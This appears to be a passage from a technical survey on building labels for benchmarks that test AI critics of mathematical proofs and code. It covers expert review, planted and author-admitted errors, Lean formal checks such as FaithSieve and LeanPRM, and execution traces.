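*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) provides related evidence. It measured the chance that the model rates a flawed proof as more suspicious than a sound one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole research-level proofs and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors. It had no expert comments in either case, so a grader that has them should have an even easier task.

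Without an expert label, the grader's systematic errors become part of the benchmark. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a model to check whether solutions were complete and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. The two disagreed on 17 solutions, and a manual check found the first model wrong on 13. In ten of those 13, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Checking disagreements catches some of these errors, but not omissions that both models accept. If such a model graded critics, those that overlooked the same omissions would score higher than those that noticed them.

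Some circularity remains even with expert labels. On VerifierBench, gpt-oss-120b grades its own critiques as well as those of other models. It ranked second to last, so any bias toward its own critiques cannot have helped it much. The model-written assessments shown to the experts may also have influenced some labels. And if an expert misses an error, the instructions require the grader to give zero to a critic that finds it.

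A 96.7% agreement rate is also too low to reliably rank models with close scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 0.2 points, and changing a few grades could reverse their order.

Kong and colleagues used the same grader to train a critic. Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts raised its balanced F1 on 94 held-out proofs from 61.5 to 66.4, and rewarding it for correct reasons as well brought the score to 69.0. These scores count only verdicts, so rewarding correct reasons may also improve a critic's verdicts, but a gain of 2.6 points on 94 proofs is weak evidence.

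### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Most critics in these tests err towards acceptance. In Hard2Verify, weaker critics differ from stronger ones mainly in how many flawed solutions they accept. On VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the sound proofs but also 62% of the flawed ones.

The errors that critics miss tend to be ones that require looking at the argument as a whole. Kong and colleagues classified the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. In 99 of them, the problem was faulty reasoning or an incomplete or badly connected argument, while only one involved an unsupported assumption or a misapplied theorem. A critic that checks each line against the one before it can easily overlook a case the proof omits.

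GPT-5.5 also rejects sound proofs. Excessive strictness accounted for 98.9% of its wrong rejections, such as rejecting a stability argument that uses a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. The problem was worse on harder material. On 91 proofs at doctoral-exam level, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the sound ones, and its balanced F1 with reasons fell to 58.0, ten points below GLM-5.2's.

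Some of these rejections may be reasonable given the prompt, which instructs critics to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it adequately, and to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. A critic that follows these instructions literally will object to omissions that an expert would accept.

The labels also depend on whether an omission is conventional. A conventional omission leaves the proof sound, but any other small missing justification is a recoverable error, so the proof counts as flawed. If two experts disagree about whether readers can be expected to fill in a particular step, a critic's objection to the omission is correct under one expert's label and a wrong rejection under the other's.

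A critic trained on the experts' labels can learn where they draw this line. Kong and colleagues trained a critic whose full version accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate readings. When only verdicts counted, this version scored 82.1 on the 94 held-out proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The lead is probably due in part to better checking, but familiarity with these experts' standards may also contribute.

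### Comparing critics at the same level of strictness

Balanced F1 depends both on how well a critic recognises errors and on how confident it must be before reporting one. Opus 4.8 might be worse than GPT-5.5 at recognising errors, or it might detect many of the same errors but report only those it identifies with high confidence. A single score per critic cannot distinguish between these explanations.

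*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* caps the share of sound proofs a critic may wrongly reject, for example at 5%, and measures how many flawed proofs the critic rejects within that limit. This requires a graded answer from the critic rather than a yes or no. A simple way to get one is to ask the critic the same question 16 times and count the rejections. Researchers can then adjust how many of the 16 answers must be rejections for the proof to count as rejected, until the critic meets the limit.

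The measure suits settings where sound proofs are rare and an expert will read everything the critic passes. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are sound, *R* the share of flawed proofs the critic rejects, and *W* the share of sound proofs it wrongly rejects. For each sound proof that gets through, the expert reads an average of

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *W*)]

proofs.

In results from October 2026, gpt-oss-120b rejected 69.2% of the flawed Hard2Verify solutions by repeated voting within the 5% limit. It rejected 84.7% when it first proposed possible errors and then judged whether each was imaginary, minor or substantial. Only substantial errors led to rejection, which should reduce the excessive strictness seen in GPT-5.5. If one proof in a hundred were sound and these rates still held, the expert would read about 33 proofs for each sound one with voting and 17 with the second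 method.

These rates are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same proofs used for the test. Hard2Verify has only 42 sound solutions, so a 5% limit allows two wrong rejections, and one disputed label can move the threshold. The measure also counts only verdicts, so a critic can do well by rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

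## Errors known in advance or admitted later

Experts can label only the errors they notice, so their labels tend to leave out errors that most experts overlook. Researchers can get around this by planting errors in correct texts, so that they know the locations in advance, or by collecting errors that authors admitted after publication.

### How OpenAI planted bugs in code

The best-known planted errors come from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. OpenAI's contractors took ordinary ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python code and added a subtle bug to each, which the team called tampering. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three runs.

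OpenAI did not strictly enforce this last rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for other critics and the researchers to find. The team twice updated the critic that contractors had to fool, so contractors designed much of the later code to get past an early CriticGPT.

The team used most of the tampered code for training and kept some for testing. For training, the contractor who had planted a bug ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug, and the team used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

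For comparison, other contractors reviewed tampered code without knowing what was wrong with it. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4%. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers.

McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also point to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could surely have beaten the models of the time.

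A critic that lists many possible problems is more likely to include the planted one, so the number of comments matters. The models also raised more trivial objections and invented more bugs than the contractors did. Planted bugs only test whether a critic finds a known error, so false alarms have to be measured separately.

### Scoring critics that find more than the reviewers

A description of a planted bug, written by the person who inserted it, helps a grader in the same way as an expert's comments on a proof. In the CriticGPT study, contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial objections.

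Suppose 100 programs each contain one planted bug. Reviewers find 40 of the bugs, and a critic finds the same 40 plus 30 more. If the labels came from the reviewers, those 30 would count as false alarms, and the critic would score worse than one that found only the reviewers' 40. If the labels came from the planted bugs, the critic would get credit for all 70 and score 70%.

Planting also makes it easier to say where a bug is. In the repaired version of the largest-sum function, line 0 sets `best` to minus infinity and line 3 is `cur = max(x, cur + x)`. If a contractor changes line 0 to `best = 0`, the function returns 0 for [−3, −1] instead of −1, and the bug is on line 0 because nothing else has changed. But a critic might reasonably suggest adding a guard before line 5 instead. A grader should therefore accept any critique that correctly explains the failure, even if it doesn't name line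 0.

An error's location is less clear when someone writes a whole flawed argument instead of editing a correct one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds. For one dataset, GPT-4 altered correct solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance, and the research team reviewed the results. For another, GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. Experts, most with PhDs, then made the drafts more deceptive, with instructions to include one clear first error.

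The team then showed a model the correct and flawed versions together and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the label for 92.6% of the altered solutions but only 73.8% of the arguments for wrong answers. Comparing two versions is much easier than reviewing one, so many of the mismatches probably reflect real ambiguity about where the argument first goes wrong.

### Planted errors in mathematics and proofs

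For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, instead of contractors, rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem that does not apply. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels, far more than any of the expert-labeled proof benchmarks.

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. If the rest are similar, nearly 500 items may have a faulty change. Another 758 items test whether a critic notices redundant steps. A redundant step can be valid, so a critic that looks only for errors would correctly accept it but lose marks.

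Several of the models tested on PRMBench also have scores on ProcessBench, whose errors are natural. The table shows four of them:

| Model | ProcessBench (natural errors) | PRMBench (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 |

The benchmarks use different scoring formulas, so their score levels are not comparable. These four models rank in the same order on both, but that does not show that the benchmarks rank other models alike. GPT-4o is 26 points behind o1-mini on natural errors but only 2 points behind on planted ones. GPT-4o planted those errors itself, which may have affected its score, and o1-mini's PRMBench score comes from a sample of 394 items. All four models are now old. People scored 83.8 on PRMBench.

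Song and colleagues also tested whether reward models with high PRMBench scores were better at choosing the best of eight solutions to a problem. They found almost no relationship, but the seven models' scores at choosing solutions differed by at most about 2.5 points, so the test could hardly have detected one.

More recent benchmarks plant errors in harder material. For *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 planted 713 errors in papers accepted at a major machine learning conference. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's key claims. In late 2025, GPT 5 was the best of five critics, but the ten locations it ranked most likely included the planted error in only 39.1% of cases, and its top three did in 19.2%. GPT 5 had planted 265 of the errors itself, which makes its lead harder to interpret.

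Anyone who plants an error in a proof or program has to understand it well enough to tell how the change affects it. In the proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, changing "at least one factor is even" to "exactly one factor is even" makes a step false but barely harms the argument. Deleting the case *n* = 3*k* + 2 does more damage, but it is unclear whether step 3 or step 4 should be labeled as the error.

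Recchia and colleagues' experience suggests that models often fail to introduce a reasonable error into a solution. They had expert-written solutions to 187 problems, but kept only 95 after reviewing GPT-4's altered versions. They dropped the rest because GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error, or because the original solution was wrong or too brief for them to verify.

### Errors already in the original

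A planted error is the first error only if everything before it is correct. If the original text already had a mistake, a critic that correctly reports it loses marks. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce this risk, though they note that peer review does not remove it.

A single reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a text is sound. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who re-rated answers from this set without a critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

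The problem also affects recent benchmarks of programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models rejected supposedly correct programs 195 times. A later review found that 137 of these rejections (70%) were apparently justified, while the other 58 were of programs not shown to be defective. The reviewers already knew the results, which may have influenced their judgements, but even a much lower figure would change how strict a critic appears to be.

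One solution is to plant errors in proofs that must be correct. For *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), an automatic theorem prover wrote 38 proofs that were correct by construction, and the researchers added random errors to some of them. Critics had to report the first error. However, random changes to machine-written proofs may not closely resemble the mistakes that people and language models make. The benchmark also includes proofs by language models to add variety.

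### Planted errors against natural ones

OpenAI also tested its critics on natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, using answers that a contractor had rated poorly because of a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to catch. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones about 63% of the time on the natural bugs and more than 80% of the time on the planted ones. But a person had already found every natural bug in the set, so the set favored the human reviewers and provides little evidence about natural bugs that people miss.

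Training on planted bugs also left CriticGPT with a weakness. Without an additional search step that produced longer critiques, it tended to leave out types of error that were rare among those bugs. A benchmark made only of planted errors would not reveal this.

In other studies, natural errors were harder to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. For the kinds that a language model had to judge, the system withheld 70–90% of the altered answers, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself.

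The 43.7% figure is even less impressive than it looks, because the system also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers in their unaltered form. The planted errors came from the same checklist the system used to check answers, while natural errors could be of any kind.

*DataTrace* (2026) found the opposite for models that trace faults in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform data. GPT-5 named the right cause first for 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the natural ones, GPT-5-mini for 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o-mini for 11% and 10%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in six. The natural faults came from only ten incidents, and the two sets had no types of fault in common.

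These results suggest that a critic's score on planted errors is a poor estimate of how many natural errors it would catch. The difficulty of planted errors depends on how the planter chose them. Contractors who had to fool a critic made difficult bugs, while a checklist produced easy ones. Planted errors may still rank critics correctly, as they did in *DataTrace*, but a comparison of three models is limited evidence.

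Planted errors may also be easier to explain. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, models correctly rejected programs with planted bugs 3,643 times, and their explanations identified the planted change in 99.5% of those cases. On the natural errors in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 gave the wrong location for the first error in more than a quarter of the flawed proofs it rejected. Finding a bug in a program differs from finding a gap in a proof, so planting may explain only part of the difference.

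Researchers can base planted errors on natural ones. For *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal proofs, Claude sorted the mistakes of two families of theorem-proving models into types, and a language model then planted errors of those types. This should make the planted errors more realistic, but only for the kinds of mistakes those two families tend to make.

### Errors that authors admitted later

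Published mathematics contains natural errors that experts missed at first, and authors sometimes disclose them. Barkallah and colleagues used these disclosures to build ArxivMathGradingBench, a set of 100 research papers with 109 known errors. They searched for mathematics papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose authors later uploaded a new version with a note about fixing a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. A language model filtered the notes, and the team checked the results by hand. Critics read the uncorrected version of each paper.

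The errors vary in importance. One author wrote that a lemma's proof was incorrect and that it was no longer known whether the main result was true. Another corrected a lemma after a colleague noticed a calculation mistake, and the main results did not change.

The labels are less precise than step numbers. They usually identify a lemma or theorem, whose proof may be several pages long, and do not describe the error. A critic can therefore get credit for identifying the faulty lemma even if its explanation of the error is wrong.

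Barkallah et al. tested GPT-5.4 mini with two methods, reading each paper directly and checking it in separate blocks. They ran each method up to eight times per paper and pooled the objections. After eight runs, each method still missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors. Both also reported several errors per paper that did not match any label. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so stronger critics would probably find more.

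Some of those unmatched objections may be correct, because the authors' notes list only the errors they knew about and chose to disclose. Suppose a critic makes ten objections and two match the list. Its measured precision, the share of its objections that count as correct, is 20%. If three of the other eight are also correct, its true precision is 50%. Measured precision is therefore a lower bound, as long as the objections that match the list are correct. When labels give only a location, some matching objections may be wrong.

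*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collects 91 errors from 83 scientific papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors, and counts every other objection as false. OpenAI's o3, the best critic at the time, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Son and colleagues examined some of the models' objections with experts and concluded that real errors missing from the list were highly unlikely to affect the benchmark's results.

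That assumption looks less safe for newer critics. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 mistakes that a GPT-5-based tool had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2%. But counting every unmatched objection as correct would be equally wrong. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models about articles from eight journals, and the models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles. A spot check found that some of these reports were wrong and others concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point.

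Recall is the share of known errors that a critic finds, so it leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. If those errors are harder to find, the critic's recall on all errors would be lower than its measured recall.

Evidence from software suggests that errors missed by the original reviewers are also harder for AI reviewers to catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) traced confirmed bugs back to the code changes that introduced them and asked AI reviewers to examine those changes. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged into the main code and 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs that nobody has found yet may be even harder to catch.

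### Models that have seen the correction

Disclosed errors and their corrections are public, so a model trained after a correction may have read the new version of the paper or the author's note naming the faulty lemma. It could then identify the error from memory. All the errors in ArxivMathGradingBench carry this risk. GPT-5.4 mini missed 40% of them, and if memory helped it, it would have missed more without that help. Memory is less of a concern when comparing two methods that use the same model, since both have the same training.

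The risk grows as benchmarks age. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reused 29 errors in equations and proofs from the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading, and a tool that made many coordinated calls to the same model found 26 (89.7%).

Son and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards so that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to have seen them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer and may have seen them. The tool also uses Google search to check for invented papers and theorems, and a search about a retracted paper could return its retraction notice. Jayaram et al. also used a more lenient grader than the original study and only a subset of its errors, so the rise from 21.1% can't be attributed to better models alone.

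Planted errors are safer because no correction of them exists, but a model may remember the original text and notice what has changed. Xi and colleagues used papers first posted after January 2025, when the training data of most of their critics had already ended. They acknowledge that developers may still have used newer data in later stages of training. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) similarly excludes models trained on PRM800K when using PRMBench, whose correct solutions come from PRM800K.

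### What to check before using the labels

For planted errors, the checks concern the change and the text around it:

- **The change causes a real failure.** In the repaired largest-sum function, replacing `max(x, cur + x)` with `x + max(0, cur)` alters the line but not the result. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine learning code, separates bugs that affect performance from changes that have no effect. Recchia and colleagues kept GPT-4's altered programs only if they failed a test.
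- **The change does not give itself away.** McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tampered code and found that small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.
- **The critic accepts the original.** A critic that makes the same objection to the unaltered text has not detected the planted error. Experts should look at a sample of its other objections to the original, since some may be real errors.

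For admitted errors, they concern the disclosure and what the critic could have known:

- **The author's note identifies the error.** *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 papers that may have been withdrawn because of critical errors. Only 2,190 of the withdrawal notes clearly specified the error.
- **The error is visible in the version the critic reads.** Son and colleagues checked the archived version of each paper and excluded errors that a reader could confirm only with outside data or code.
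- **The critic cannot look up the answer.** When Barkallah and colleagues let critics search the web while reviewing the First Proof solutions, they blocked the project's website and GitHub and inspected the list of sites visited.
- **The critic is not relying on memory.** Researchers can compare its results on errors disclosed before and after its training data ends. They can also show it the corrected paper. If it still objects to the same lemma, it may be remembering the author's note, although the correction could also contain a new mistake.

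## Labels from proof checkers, tests and counterexamples

Labels for planted and admitted errors depend on a person who knows where the mistake is. A computer can check some steps without that knowledge, by testing a proof step in Lean, a formal language in which software verifies every inference, or by running a program and recording what happens. These checks are very reliable, but each covers only the exact statement or input that someone supplies.

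### Turning a sentence into a Lean statement

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, writing such proofs took far too much work to be practical for labeling. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

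Before Lean can check a step written in ordinary prose, a person or, more usually, a language model has to translate the step into a Lean statement and find a formal proof of it. Lean then checks the proof, but not whether the statement means the same thing as the original step.

Take the flawed proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*. Step 1 claims that exactly one of the factors *n* − 1, *n* and *n* + 1 is even, which is false for odd *n*. A model might translate it like this:

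```
theorem step1 (n : ℤ) :
    Even (n - 1) ∨ Even n ∨ Even (n + 1)
```

Here ℤ stands for the integers and ∨ means "or". In logic, "or" allows more than one option to hold, so the translation means "at least one factor is even". That statement is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A labeler who relied on Lean's acceptance would mark a false step as correct.

A check can also mislead when the translation is perfect, if it covers too much:

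```
theorem whole (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

This is what the problem asks for, and a model can prove it by checking the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. But that proof doesn't use the argument in the text, so it bypasses both the false step 1 and the missing case *n* = 3*k* + 2. Wang and colleagues, who built FaithSieve, call a change of meaning a semantic mismatch and an overly broad target a locality mismatch.

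Formal translation seems to change the meaning of incorrect steps more often than that of correct ones. In *LeanSide* (2026), Guo, Kothari and colleagues studied a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, using proofs from a university linear algebra course. Experts compared the translations with the originals and judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

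In 12 cases the cause was a small mistake that Lean could not process, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the step was wrong, but it kept rewriting the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's error.

### How FaithSieve uses Lean

FaithSieve is a critic that uses Lean to help find errors, but doctoral students in mathematics provided the labels for scoring it. They found 153 of the 350 olympiad proofs and 130 of the 200 university proofs to be sound. The errors in the rest are natural, because GPT-4o was instructed to write complete proofs and was not asked to include mistakes.

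To keep the checks local, FaithSieve divides a proof into small units and treats each one as a transition between states. A state consists of the facts available at that point and the goal still to be proved. A model then rates how suspicious each transition looks. The system concentrates on the earliest suspicious transition and up to six before it, because an error sometimes becomes noticeable only when later steps build on it. On the olympiad proofs, it selected about five of the 16 transitions in an average proof for closer checking.

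For each selected transition, the system writes one or more obligations, which are statements that must be true if the transition is valid. Their form depends on what the transition does:

| Transition | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Adds a fact | The fact follows from those already available |
| Rewrites an expression | The rewriting or calculation is valid |
| Splits into cases | The cases cover every possibility |
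| Chooses a particular object | The object has the required property |
| Replaces the goal | Proving the new goal is enough to prove the old one |

In the divisibility proof, the obligation for the case split would be that every integer has the form 3*k* or 3*k* + 1. The number 5 has neither form, so checking this obligation would expose the missing case. If a transition both adds a fact and replaces the goal, the system checks the fact separately. Otherwise the proof could use an unproved claim to justify the new goal.

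A model then translates the obligation into Lean, and another call to a model compares the translation with the original. It produces a faithfulness score,

*S* = √(*P* × *C*) × *H*.

*P* measures how well the translation preserves the premises, and *C* does the same for the conclusion. Each is an average over the separate parts of the original, with 1 for a part that is exactly preserved and 0 for one that is missing or contradicted. *H* is the average of five broader ratings, which cover whether the statement:

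- concerns the same inference;
- uses the same objects;
- keeps the direction of the implication;
- keeps assumptions and conclusions in their roles;
- is a direct mathematical statement and not an empty or trivial one.

If a translation drops one of four premises and is otherwise perfect, *P* is 0.75 and *S* is √0.75, or about 0.87. If only the direction rating is 0, *S* is still 0.8, even though the translation might state the converse of the original. Wang and colleagues therefore also require direction, roles and conclusion to pass separately.

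Once a statement passes, the system tries to prove it in Lean. If the step looks wrong, the system tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample instead. It sends purely numerical claims to an ordinary calculation program. If it finds no proof in Lean within ten minutes, it marks the result "inconclusive" and does not count it as evidence of an error.

With GPT-5.4, this method gave exactly the right label for 81.43% of the olympiad proofs, compared with 72.29% when the same model judged each proof directly. The published counts show where the improvement came from:

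| Olympiad proofs | Direct judging | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and accepted | 120 of 153 | 139 of 153 |
| Flawed, with the right step named | 133 of 197 | 146 of 197 |
| Flawed, with the wrong step named | 56 of 197 | 43 of 197 |
| Flawed, but accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |

FaithSieve got 32 more labels right than GPT-5.4, 19 of them by accepting sound proofs that GPT-5.4 had rejected. It also located errors better but accepted just as many flawed proofs. On the university proofs, exact accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5%.

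Much of the gain on the olympiad proofs depended on filtering the Lean results. When the system reviewed small transitions without formal checks, it scored 73.4%. With formal checks but a loosened or disabled faithfulness filter, it scored 70.9%, lower than GPT-5.4 scored without Lean.

The filter still accepts many unfaithful translations. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, of which the filter had accepted 13. Some of these were trivially true, and others had extra assumptions or a weaker conclusion. Most translations were faithful to begin with, so 89% of the accepted statements were faithful. That may be adequate for a critic that combines several kinds of evidence, but a person should read the Lean statements before anyone uses the results as labels.

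FaithSieve also uses far more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than direct judging, about 137 times as many in a test on 50 problems. Using a similar number of tokens for repeated direct judgments does not seem to work as well. On 200 items from BIG-Bench Mistake, a vote among 241 direct judgments by a smaller model was right 51.0% of the time, while FaithSieve with the same model was right 61.0%.

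An example from Wang and colleagues shows how little of the surrounding text a Lean proof covers. A solution concludes that *a* = 4/3 from the equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14. Lean verified that *a* is not 4/3, but the explanation printed beside the Lean statement wrongly gives the correct value as 4/5. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* = 8/5. The mistake in the explanation doesn't affect the Lean result, which concerns only 4/3.

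### A failed formalization is not a mathematical error

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to create the labels. They gave a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, a theorem to prove in numbered steps. Each step had a sentence of ordinary mathematics and Lean code meant to carry it out. The model got no feedback from Lean, because with feedback it would have fixed the mistakes the researchers wanted to label.

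Lean checked the code. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step counted as incorrect. By convention, every later step also counted as incorrect, even if it was valid. This produced 10,634 labeled proofs, containing 152,005 steps, without human annotation.

Code can fail even when the mathematics is correct. The model may apply a library theorem whose formal conditions do not quite match, or use an automatic tool on an argument the tool cannot finish. In the LeanSide study, the system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct and faithfully translated steps (4%). Some of these steps used an unusual strategy that the system's library did not support. Others introduced a matrix without giving its dimensions, which a human reader would have inferred.

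Even an obvious step can be very hard to formalize. Lance Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example from a classic proof about randomized algorithms. One step assumes that if a computer can run a certain test quickly, it can also run the test on several slightly altered inputs and report whether any of them passed. Fortnow considers this so obvious that he left it out of an earlier write-up, but formalizing it in Lean is very complicated.

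Another part of the same proof does have a small gap. It needs *n*ᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ to be less than 1, which fails for some short inputs, such as *n* = 2, 3 and 4 when *k* = 2. People usually skip the separate argument for these cases on paper, but Lean requires it. A failure in Lean can therefore come from a clumsy formalization, an omission that experts would forgive, or a real error.

To separate these causes, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a second model read Lean's error message. This model could repair a syntax error once; otherwise, it sorted the failure into one of ten classes, six mathematical and four related to the formalization. They then had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 "correct" labels, but found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labeled incorrect.

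In a further audit, Opus 5 checked 30 flagged steps from each of six classes. In the four classes related to formalization, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed every proof whose first failure was in one of these four classes. The removed proofs made up more than a third of those labeled incorrect.

The filter was sensible but left a good deal of noise. In the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound. These classes account for about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If Opus 5 is right, at least a fifth of the first-error labels in the final dataset are on sound steps. The estimate is rough because it comes from 60 steps and a single model's judgment.

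Labels of "correct" seem much safer, but they also need some checks. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one proof in their training data that contained `sorry` but was labeled correct.

Some labels are also odd because of how the method treats unfinished proofs. One proof stops after step 19, which reads "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i." The label marks step 19 as incorrect, although naming a sum is not an error. As with missing cases in Hard2Verify, a critic would have to know the convention to give the expected answer.

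The labels were still useful for training. A small model trained on them scored 72.8 at judging whole solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1 for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. On ProcessBench, the model trained on PRM800K was ahead, by 83.0 to 74.9. The comparison does not show that Lean labels are better than human ones, since LeanPRM also contains proofs and PRM800K contains short-answer solutions. A benchmark needs cleaner labels than a training set, because a critic that judges correctly is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong.

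### Running the program

A computer can check a program by running it. A failing test shows that the program has a bug but not where it is, and passing even many tests is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

The faulty largest-sum function fails only when every number in the list is negative. Suppose a tester generates random lists of ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. On average, one list in 1,024 will be entirely negative. A hundred such tests would miss the bug about 91% of the time, and a thousand would still miss it about 38% of the time.

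Execution traces give more detail than a pass or fail result. For *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had a language model insert print statements into Python programs, for example after important assignments and just before a function returns, then ran the programs to record the true values. The tested model has to predict each value in turn, so its first wrong prediction gives a first-error label for its reasoning without human judgment.

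| Model | Correct final outputs | Correct intermediate values |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner-7B | 85.6% | 63.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6% | 80.7% |

CodeReasoner-7B's training mainly rewarded correct final outputs. StepCodeReasoner's also rewarded correct intermediate values, which narrowed the gap between accuracy on final outputs and on intermediate values. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that a model can predict the right output despite wrong reasoning, much as models in ProcessBench reached right answers through wrong steps. The percentages do not show how often this happened, because one counts programs and the other counts printed values. CodeReasoner-7B may also have scored lower on intermediate values partly because it had not practiced predicting them in this format.

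These labels measure whether a model understands what a program does, even if the program is wrong. If the largest-sum function runs on [−3, −1], a print statement after the loop will show that `best` is 0. A model that predicts 0 is marked correct, even though the function should have found −1. To label the bug, someone would also have to supply the values the program should produce.

Wang, Li and colleagues also do not allow print statements inside loops, because the traces would become too long. On [4, −5, 2], the running sum `cur` is arguably wrong after the second number but right again by the end of the loop, so a print statement after the loop would show nothing unusual.

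### Errors are easier to confirm than correctness

A solution in FaithSieve's olympiad set includes the step *X*² + 7 = (*X*² + 2)² + (−1)² + (−1)² + (−1)², meant to express *X*² + 7 as a sum of four squares. The step is false because at *X* = 1 the left side is 8 and the right side is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12.

The value *X* = 1 is a witness, an object that lets others confirm an error by a simple check. Finding a witness may take a strong critic, but a weak critic, a short program or a school pupil can verify it. Nobody needs to trust the critic that found it or follow its reasoning.

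Checking a few examples usually can't prove that a step is correct. The expressions *X*² + 7 and 8*X* are equal at *X* = 1 and *X* = 7, but not at *X* = 0. Enough matching values do prove that two polynomials are the same, but most mathematical claims need a complete proof. A label of −1 means that every step is correct, so it requires a proof of each one.

A first-error label of 4 means that step 4 is wrong and steps 0 to 3 are correct. A counterexample to the claim in step 4 proves only that there is an error at step 4 or earlier, because the false claim may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Locating the first error therefore also requires verifying the earlier steps.

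Some errors have no witness of this kind. In the divisibility proof, 3 divides the product for every *n*, so no number can refute that claim. A critic can instead point to *n* = 5, which neither of the listed cases covers. But if a proof asserts a true claim without an adequate reason, there may be no object to point to, and Lean's failure to find a proof does not establish whether the step is an error.

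### AI proofs that come with Lean versions

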